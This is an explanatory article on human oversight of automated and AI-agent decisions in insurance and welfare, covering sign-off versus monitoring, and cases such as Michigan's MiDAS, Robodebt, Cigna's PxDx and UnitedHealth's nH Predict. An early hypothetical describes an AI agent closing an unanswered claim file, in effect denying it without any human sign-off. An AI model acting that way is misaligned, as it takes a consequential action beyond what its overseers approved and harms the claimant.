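# Human oversight of AI agents that act without review: when people should sign off, and who answers for the result

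## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people approve, watch or correct what a computer system does to somebody. Insurers, lenders, retailers and public agencies use software to route claims and applications, flag suspected fraud and set prices. Software now handles many cases from receipt to outcome with no human step, which insurers call straight-through processing. More recently, some companies have given this work to AI agents, which pursue a goal by planning and taking several actions with software tools rather than only returning an answer.

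Companies and lawmakers use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people about AI agents. Strictly, it means that a person must approve an automated output before it takes effect, a step called a sign-off. Used loosely, it can mean almost any human involvement with the system. The difference matters most for adverse decisions, which harm the person concerned, such as a denied claim, a fraud accusation or a higher price.

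### A motor claim and a price quote

Suppose a driver comes back to a supermarket car park and finds the side of her car caved in. She reports it in the usual way, through her insurer's app, where a bot asks when and where it happened and collects photographs. Insurers call this report the first notice of loss. The insurer has decided nothing yet, but a wrong date entered now will stay on the claim until it closes.

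Next, software reads the documents and extracts the registration number, date and repair cost from the garage's estimate. The estimate may be a phone photo of a crumpled page, so the software can misread €1,900 as €7,900. The coverage check follows. Swiss Re's *Get claims smart* lists common questions in life and health insurance: whether the policy covers the event, whether all the documents are in, and whether anything points to misrepresentation or fraud. A car damage claim raises the same questions and also involves a deductible, the part of the loss that the driver pays herself.

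The next step is routing. A small, simple claim may go straight to payment, while one with an injury or a dispute about fault joins a queue for a human handler. Lemonade, a New York insurer that sells mostly through its own app and website, has its claims bot choose the handler based on each expert's specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025.

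Around this point, a model gives the claim a fraud score. A high score sends the file to investigators, so in practice scoring and routing are hard to separate. Finally, the insurer pays the driver's claim in full, pays less, or refuses it.

A quote has fewer steps and takes seconds. The same driver, shopping for a new policy, enters her age, address and car. The system adds data from elsewhere, estimates what she will cost in claims, applies the company's pricing rules and shows a price. Some of the data can come from the car. In certain markets, Lemonade uses vehicle telemetry to tell human-driven miles from autonomous ones, and charges much less for the autonomous miles. Whether she buys or leaves, it is unlikely that anyone looks at the quote again.

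At each of these steps a person could hold the work until they approve it, could watch and step in, or could be absent.

| Step | A person approves | A person monitors | No person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clerk confirms the facts with the driver | A supervisor samples the bot's conversations | The bot opens the file |
| Document reading | A handler confirms each figure | Staff compare a weekly sample with the originals | The figures pass straight on |
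| Coverage check | A handler confirms that the policy applies | A handler sees the result and can reopen it | The result stands |
| Routing | A team leader assigns each case | A team leader watches the queues and moves cases | Software assigns, and nobody watches the queues |
| Fraud score | An investigator confirms a flag before it has any effect | Analysts count how many flags turn out wrong | A high score freezes the payment |
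| Payment or denial | A handler signs off | A handler can stop a payment or letter before it leaves | The money or the refusal goes out |
| Price quote | An underwriter approves the price | A pricing team watches averages and outliers | The website shows the price |

Nothing obliges a company to stay in one column all the way down, and the insurers described below don't.

### Rules, scores and agents

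Different kinds of software can carry out these steps, and they fail in different ways. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as paying any windscreen claim under €500 if the policy was in force. Staff wrote the rule, and anyone can read it and know beforehand what it will do with a given case. If the rule is wrong, it makes the same kind of error every time.

A predictive score comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases. The model turns the driver's claim into a number, say 0.83 for likelihood of fraud. The number has no effect until somebody picks a threshold and decides what happens to claims that cross it, and those human choices matter as much as the model. Suppose, using made-up but plausible figures, that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. The model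 gets about 95% of all claims right, yet three quarters of its flags are false positives, cases that the system flags although nothing is wrong with them. That may be tolerable if a flag means that an investigator spends ten minutes with the file, but much less so if it freezes the money.

An agent gets a goal and a set of tools. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, a trade-press report of February 2026, describes insurance agents that read emails and scanned forms, apply policy rules, pass exceptions to human adjusters and in many cases trigger payments, document requests or notices to customers. With rules and scores, somebody sets out the steps beforehand, so a company can put a person at any step it chooses. An agent decides some of the steps while it runs. Given the driver's claim to settle, it might order a second estimate, message her for a clearer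 photograph, and close the file when she hasn't answered in two weeks. Closing the file effectively denies her claim, but no person signs off on it because nobody thought to include it in the list of denials that need a sign-off.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version of this problem. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining requests, dozens of items an hour. Each action matters little, but together they can do serious damage. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she learns of the harm after it has happened.

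*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent on a long task. That seems right, or nearly so, for *every* action, but some actions can still wait for a person. A company can let an agent do all the preparation for a payment and still require a person to approve the payment itself, provided the company knows in advance which actions are consequential. The closed file in the driver's case is an example of what happens when a company doesn't know this.

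### Gates, switches and other labels

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot complete an action until a person approves or changes it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but a person monitors it and can step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They argue that the difference is one of kind, although it looks small on an old engineering scale of automation levels they cite, where a computer that acts only if the human approves sits one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto.

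An AI agent might draft a letter refusing a driver's claim. One office holds the letter until a handler clicks to approve it, while another sends it at five o'clock unless the handler stops it. The two offices may look identical on an ordinary day, but if the handler is off sick, only the second office sends the refusal.

Timing also matters, because a supervisor who can stop a letter before it leaves can help this driver, while an auditor who reads it a week later can help only future claimants. On Baum and Laux's account, a nightly check of the whole batch before release counts as live supervision, since the letters have not yet taken effect. They also describe an earlier form of on-the-loop control, anticipatory oversight, in which a person decides before the agent acts what its limits and rules are and when it must stop and ask. One employee can hold several of these positions at once.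 If she signs off every refusal, monitors the queues and sets the fraud threshold, she is in the loop only for the refusals.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses *human in command* to mean ultimate human authority over a system, including one that runs autonomously, and credits the term to European Union guidelines of 2019. An executive who can withdraw the claims bot is in command of it, even if she has never seen a claim.

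In a *deferral*, a system hands a case to a person under a rule set in advance, for instance when an estimate is illegible. In an *override*, a reviewer replaces the system's output with a different decision. Under the EU's AI Act, the *provider* is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it, and the *deployer* is the body that uses it. If an insurer buys its fraud score from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. European and British law also have their own tests for when a decision counts as automated, and these do not correspond exactly to gates and switches.

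Authors do not use the labels consistently, partly because the labels have several ancestors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents accidental harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the person's input helps to train the model. Someone who labels training examples in the last of these senses has no say over any driver's claim. The differences don't stop there:

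- *AI and Human Oversight* reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems, a restriction that the causal definition lacks.
- *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) stretches both phrases over the whole life of a system, from requirements and design to governance.
- *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and colleagues connect the same phrase with limits that people set in advance.
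- Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a statement of March 2026 by the German insurer, explains its "human-in-the-loop oversight" as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene. By the definitions above, that is a human on the loop.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the metaphor itself does harm. A remotely operated robot has a real control loop, in which sensors send signals in, instructions go back out, and a person can be part of the circuit. A claims decision has no such return path. In everyday use, a colleague who promises to "keep you in the loop" is promising to inform you, usually on the understanding that you won't need to do anything. So a company can use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when they have only awareness, or less. Wilson, Swana and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the human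 has and what evidence there is for it. This is good advice, and equally useful to readers who want to keep the phrase.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on the gate-and-switch account, holds that even a real gate supplies no oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine. Baum and Laux make the underlying point that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. Two familiar ways to lose that capacity are automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from having to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

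### Who gets hurt, and who notices

Routing, flagging and pricing can all go wrong for our driver, but the damage looks different each time.

A bad routing decision delays her claim. She doesn't see the decision and may assume that claims normally take this long. Early on, somebody can easily fix the mistake by moving the file. But routing can also work as a denial. If her claim lands in a queue that hardly moves, she pays for a rental car month after month and eventually takes a low offer or gives up. She has no refusal letter to appeal, and the company's count of denied claims stays the same. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, describes a mild case. After storms in Australia, small claims for spoiled food could take four days or more because the claims teams were busy with complicated ones. A four-day wait is a nuisance, but the same ordering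 of work with a longer backlog does more harm, even if nobody intends it.

A false fraud flag affects a particular person and can amount to an accusation. She will notice if the insurer freezes her payment or sends an investigator, but she may not notice if it only handles her claims more slowly from then on. Correcting the insurer's file may not clear her, because if the flag has already reached other databases, somebody has to remove it from each one. A missed fraud, by contrast, costs the insurer money and eventually raises other customers' premiums slightly.

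Pricing harms are small and spread out. If a model overcharges each household in a neighbourhood by €60 a year, nobody there can tell, because each customer sees only her own price, and hardly anyone would fight over that sum anyway. If someone discovers the error, the company can refund the people who bought cover, but it can't do much for those who saw the quote and went without. Having a person sign off on each quote would be nearly useless, however attentive the reviewer, because the error shows only when someone compares many quotes.

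### What insurers let run alone

Most of the public figures come from the insurers themselves, in documents for investors or customers, and deserve the usual caution.

Lemonade reports the most automation. It says that at the end of 2025 its bot took 96% of first notices without human intervention, and that roughly 55% of its claims were automated, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish. The share of automated claims seems to have been flat for a while, since Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (2025), an interview published in March 2025, gives the same figure. The company has a clear financial reason to automate more. According to Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025), its cost of handling claims had fallen to 7% of gross earned premium, and it expected to halve that ratio.

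The meaning of "automated" is less clear. Lemonade (2021) promised in a blog post, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." But in its annual report for 2025, the company writes that its bot often settles claims within seconds, and it describes those claims as "paid or declined". The two statements would be consistent if the refusals came from fixed rules, such as rejecting a loss below the deductible, and the company did not count those rules as AI. This is a guess, and a customer refused in three seconds would struggle to see the difference. Lemonade also says that in many cases a human reviews the incident before the company approves a claim, so the fastest payments are not representative of all claims.

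Allianz runs different arrangements in different places. Its Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils in a power cut, up to 500 Australian dollars. Allianz describes seven agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent guards the data; others check the cover, confirm that the weather event happened, look for signs of fraud and work out the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for a human, who makes the payment decision. All of this takes less than five minutes up to the human review. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," an Allianz executive says there. That is a gate in the strict sense. (It is also, as described, a fairly fixed sequence, closer to a pipeline with AI at each station than to an agent that invents its own route. "Agentic" is as elastic a word as "loop".)

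Allianz says it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts. So the promise about payouts holds for Nemo but not for the company as a whole. In the same statement, Allianz says that potential rejections in the Australian system go to experienced handlers and that dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual outcomes. It says claims there used to take around seven days to process (the November account gave four or more) and now take less than a day. Allianz also mentions a voice assistant that routes calls for roadside help, putting urgent ones first.

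Swiss Re, a reinsurer that also insures companies directly, uses AI mainly to point things out to its staff. Its corporate arm receives more than 40,000 claims a year, and since mid-2024 a tool called ClaimsGenAI has sorted the documents and scanned them for possible fraud and for third parties who might owe the insurer money. Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* reports over 1,000 alerts for potential irregularities in the first year, roughly one for every forty claims. The company says a "significant share" of the alerts led to real savings but gives no figure, so the rate of false positives is unknown. It also says that people keep the authority to decide, but the tool still influences what they decide about, since an investigator opens the files it flags and may never open the others.

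Pricing gets the least individual attention of all. Lemonade's sales bot creates the quotes, and the company sells 98% of its policies through the bot and its software links to partners. This seems to be widely accepted, though Lemonade warns investors in its annual report that its algorithms could price policies inappropriately.

By their own account, these insurers let software pay small claims, either automatically or after a quick confirmation, and mostly reserve their staff for refusals and suspicious claims. Software also handles routing and pricing largely without review. This split makes sense if people are there to stop the machine from visibly wronging a customer. It makes less sense if they are there to find errors, since many errors occur in routing and pricing. If the purpose is to have somebody answer for the outcome, a tired handler's click may meet that requirement on paper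 while changing nothing for the driver. People disagree about which of these steps need a person, and for what purpose.

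## What happened when automated decisions ran with little or no review?

For nearly two years, the US state of Michigan let a computer system decide by itself that people had cheated on their unemployment benefits. The state later rechecked those findings by hand, along with others that had also involved an investigator. Michigan is therefore one of the few places with official error rates for fraud findings made with and without human involvement.

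### Michigan's fraud findings

The system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), ran this way from October 2013 to August 2015. It identified suspected fraud and set the penalties. Many findings relied on quarterly pay totals from employers, which the agency spread evenly across the weeks. A woman who was well paid in January, lost her job in February and then claimed benefits would seem to have worked the whole quarter.

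FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people who were fined tens of thousands of dollars. The state auditor found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

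Under pressure from reporters, auditors, a member of Congress and a federal lawsuit, the agency stopped making computer-only findings in August 2015 and began to recheck the old ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings the state had checked by then were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final count in August 2017.

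| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is roughly 34,000 reversals in the computer-only cases and 10,000 in the others. The agency said the fraud cases from the period involved 49,910 people, including nearly 5,000 cases that people had already settled through appeals. It said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

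The agency did not assign cases at random, and investigators may have received easier or harder ones, so the table doesn't show that adding an investigator halves the error rate. The recheck also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. It left out flagged claims that an investigator reviewed and cleared, so investigators may have stopped many more false accusations than the comparison suggests. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations that a person had a chance to stop.

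Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. A mismatch in wages may be good evidence of an overpayment, but it is poor evidence of intent to deceive, and MiDAS did not distinguish between the two.

The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of 6,872 reversals, all in cases with some staff involvement. Of these, 72% involved wages averaged over a quarter. Staff had let the averages through, presumably because averaging was normal practice at the agency until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. A conscientious reviewer reading one file at a time would have confirmed the mistake by following that practice.

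The other reversals were easier to prevent. In 15%, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the decision and nobody had revisited the case, and in 5% there had been no overpayment. A reviewer with time to call the claimant and read the whole file could have caught many of these errors.

### Robodebt

The Australian government made much the same mistake with averages, for longer and at greater cost. In 2015 it began a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with tax office data. Where the two differed, it relied heavily on income averaging, which treats a year's earnings as if they had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts.

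Suppose a student works full time for 20 weeks at A$1,300 a fortnight, then studies for the other 32 weeks, earning nothing and drawing a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight. She earned A$13,000 in the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight, which is A$300 above the limit and would cut her benefit by A$150. She drew the benefit for 16 fortnights, so the calculation produces a debt of A$2,400. But she owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight she claimed for.

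Income averaging works for people with steady pay all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't have steady pay. Students were especially exposed to errors because the Australian tax year and academic year differ.

Robodebt also moved the burden of proof from the department to the individual. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches by hand. Now the department asked people to explain the difference themselves, and used the average if they did not reply or could not supply better figures. Someone asked in 2016 might have to find payslips from a café job in 2011. Michigan's experience suggests how hard such records are to get. When its agency rechecked the averaged cases, it often struggled to get weekly wages from employers,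 even with the state's authority.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to call witnesses, then spent almost a year on the affair. It heard that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality, and it heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after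 receiving debt notices. Its final report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

People who carefully reviewed individual cases found this fault years before the scheme ended, but nobody with the power to change the rule acted on it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous decisions in which the first tier of the country's administrative appeals tribunal rejected income averaging. Each decision dealt with one person's debt, and the department went on using the method for everybody else, including the large majority who never appealed.

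### Cigna's signed denials

In Michigan's computer-only cases, nobody claimed that a person had made the decision, but at Cigna, a large American health insurer, each refusal carried a doctor's signature.

Cigna's procedure is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, described it in March 2023 with The Capitol Forum, drawing on internal documents and former employees. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each. If the codes on a claim do not match the list, software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to judge claims. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Former Cigna doctors said they signed off on the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

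According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them.

PxDx made it cheap for Cigna to refuse small claims. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, often more than the bill, so Cigna had been paying many such claims without reviewing them. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would lead it to refuse over 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

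The case for such a system is reasonable. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed it, told the reporters that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, that reviewing each by hand would be an administrative hassle, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. If the list is medically sound and the codes are right, a doctor who reads each file may add little except expense. But then the company could make it easy to send in missing information and call the refusal automatic, since a doctor's signature suggests to the patient that someone with medical training has considered her case.

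Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor became the first person to read his file with care. That doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read his records and sided with him.

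Cigna disputes much of this. It says that PxDx speeds up payment of properly coded claims and sends mismatches to medical directors for review. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, the company says that the directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits that it has used the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* reports that Cigna's chief executive later told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". He may well be right, since PxDx compares codes with a list, which is a fixed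 rule rather than AI.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that, by the patients' own account, doctors were the ones using the system. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge thought that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" would contradict the plan's plain language.

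That ruling strongly supports the view that a signature alone is not a review, but the judge assumed, as courts do at that stage, that the patients' factual allegations were true. He also dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He removed three of the six plaintiffs from the PxDx claims after Cigna supplied evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills.

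By late August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of patients on 29 October 2026. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027. A parallel suit is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors worked as their former colleagues describe.

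### UnitedHealth and the discharge date

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth raises a different possibility, that reviewers saw the problem but could do nothing about it. UnitedHealth's insurance arm is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans. These plans provide older Americans with government-funded health benefits through a private insurer. The suit concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital and supplies a target discharge date.

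The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fell at home and fractured his leg and ankle (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). His doctor recommended physical therapy. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the model to cut off payment for care that patients still needed. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* puts the resulting costs to them at up to $70,000.

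The health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents, that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the model projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, though the goal may have applied to averages over many patients, which would leave somewhat more room for individual cases. The complaint alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool as a guide.

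If the allegations are true, a case manager could have seen that a particular patient was unable to climb her own stairs, but would have risked her job by acting on it. The case manager needed permission to override the date, and better information would not have helped much.

The plaintiffs also say that the model is wrong 90% of the time, based on how often patients win when they appeal a denial. But few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are more likely to, so their success rate could be far higher than the error rate among all denials. Still, it is a bad sign that the insurer loses most of the appeals patients do file.

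Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith. Those claims depend largely on whether UnitedHealth kept its promises about how it would make decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents. UnitedHealth then tried to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits courts' power to second-guess rates that companies have filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that this attempt came more than a year too late.

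The judge allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether nH Predict had wrongly denied anybody care.

### Houses and groceries

Automated pricing has produced fewer scandals of this kind, and the most expensive known failure hurt the company that owned the software.

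Zillow, an American property website, bought houses directly from their owners through a programme called Zillow Offers. Software estimated what a house would sell for, and the company made an offer, planning to resell the house within months. In November 2021, Zillow closed the programme and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for a single quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow had been trying to buy houses faster and had limited its pricing analysts' freedom to change the algorithm's figures. No court has made a finding on that report, but it resembles what the patients allege against UnitedHealth.

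An analyst who knew the street might have spotted that a particular house backed onto a motorway, but she would have had more trouble spotting a bias in which offers owners accepted. Even if a model guesses too high as often as too low, owners are more likely to accept the high offers, so the company ends up with houses it overpaid for. Nobody can see this pattern in a single file, though it shows up quickly in the accounts when the company bears the loss.

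Customers bore the extra cost at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and partner organisations published the results of a test in which hundreds of volunteers checked the prices of the same goods, from the same shop, at the same time. Nearly three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was as much as 23% above the lowest. Instacart said these were randomised price tests and did not use shoppers' personal data. It ended the tests later that month.

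Whether anything malfunctioned is debatable, because the software was meant to try out different prices and did so. As with insurance quotes, someone reviewing one basket at a time would have seen nothing odd, and the people who compared several hundred baskets were outsiders.

### Several faults under one name

Most of the damage in these cases came from faults more specific than the lack of a human in the loop, which people often blame. Some of the cases did lack a human, but a sign-off would have fixed only a few of the faults.

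| Fault | Where it is clearest | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong rule | Averaged income in Michigan and Australia | Trying the rule on people whose weekly pay is known |
| Missing or late data | Michigan evidence that arrived after the decision | Reopening a case when new papers come in |
| Burden of proof on the accused | Robodebt's demand for old pay records | Asking why so many people did not reply |
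| No working appeal | Michigan's inadequate notices | Checking whether people received and understood them |
| A signature without review | PxDx, as former Cigna doctors describe it | Timing the reviews and reading a sample again |
| A reviewer who may not disagree | nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | Counting overrides and what happened to the staff who made them |

The faults also make each other worse. Income averaging would have done far less damage if the Australian government had needed to prove each debt before claiming it. When a rule is wrong, a good appeal route produces complaints that somebody may eventually read, but without one, managers hear nothing and can easily assume that people are satisfied. Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal is a good reason not to treat the absence of an appeal as agreement.

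A careful reviewer at the end of the process helps with missing papers, odd circumstances and plainly unsuitable refusals. She helps much less when the problem is a rule her employer has told her to apply, or a price that looks wrong only when compared with other people's prices. Experiments can test whether reviewers reliably catch even the errors visible in the cases in front of them.

### The cases nobody hears about

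All these cases became public because something went badly wrong and a reporter, auditor, lawyer or campaigner took an interest. Correct decisions, such as a windscreen claim that software pays in four seconds, don't prompt public inquiries. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the system's denials cannot be compared with the bills it paid promptly. These cases therefore cannot show how often automated decisions fail, and anyone who uses them that way will overestimate the danger.

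The same is true of decisions made without software. Staff also lose papers, misread rules and take a dislike to people, but their mistakes are spread across thousands of workers and rarely make the news. In Michigan, in the year to September 2016, after the agency had given up computer-only fraud findings, administrative law judges reversed or changed its decision in 41% of the cases before them. That figure gives little support for doing everything by hand, but it isn't the staff's error rate, because people who appeal tend to have better cases and often bring new facts, and some of the disputes may have begun under the old system.

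An error in an automated rule harms everyone the rule applies to, at the same time and in the same way, while a careless clerk harms only the people whose files she handles. Better reporting would not remove this disadvantage of automation, but a uniform error is much easier to find and undo once somebody looks for it. To learn whether clerks or automated systems make fewer mistakes overall, an agency would have to recheck a random sample of decisions from both. Michigan came fairly close to doing this, but only after it had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

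## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes but also overrule some of its correct answers. In experiments, the balance depends largely on how well the reviewers could do the task alone, and adding a reviewer can easily make the results worse.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

Suppose software has misread the €1,900 on our driver's repair estimate as €7,900, and a handler has to confirm the figure. Her screen shows a photo of the crumpled page next to the number. Although the error should be easy to catch, she could miss it for several reasons.

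A handler may trust the software's number because the software is usually right, which is called automation bias. A related problem is anchoring: people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own. A handler who has already read "7,900" may therefore read a smudged 1 on the page as a 7. Vigilance also falls when errors are rare, so after 400 correct figures she is less likely to check the next one carefully.

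Reviewers also lose skill, though this takes longer. A handler who used to work out repair costs herself would know that a dented door doesn't cost €7,900, but one who has spent three years confirming figures may not. Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when they are most needed.

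All of these make people too accepting. Researchers have also documented the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. A handler who distrusts the software might change a figure that was right. An employer who keeps warning staff about the software's errors could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. A fair test of reviewers should therefore count the errors they add as well as the ones they remove.

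### People and AI together

Lawmakers have mostly required human review without citing evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, more than half of them proposed or enacted laws. The Canadian government, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green concluded that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably do what such policies ask. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by giving people a false sense of security about faulty algorithms.

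Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score before a trial. His criticism applies to the handler who confirms a figure, but not to an analyst who compares a month of figures with the original documents. He argues that this kind of oversight is unreliable, but a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors may still be worth having.

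In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes what may be the same experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much like a sign-off.

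Vaccaro and colleagues report their results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative number means the combination did worse than what they compared it with.

| People and AI together, compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
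| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creating text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with a model did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So an insurer that gives its handlers a good model will probably get better decisions. But if the model is better than the handlers, the insurer would get more accurate decisions by using the model alone. Claims decisions are mostly among the tasks with fixed options, since the handler pays, refuses or refers the claim.

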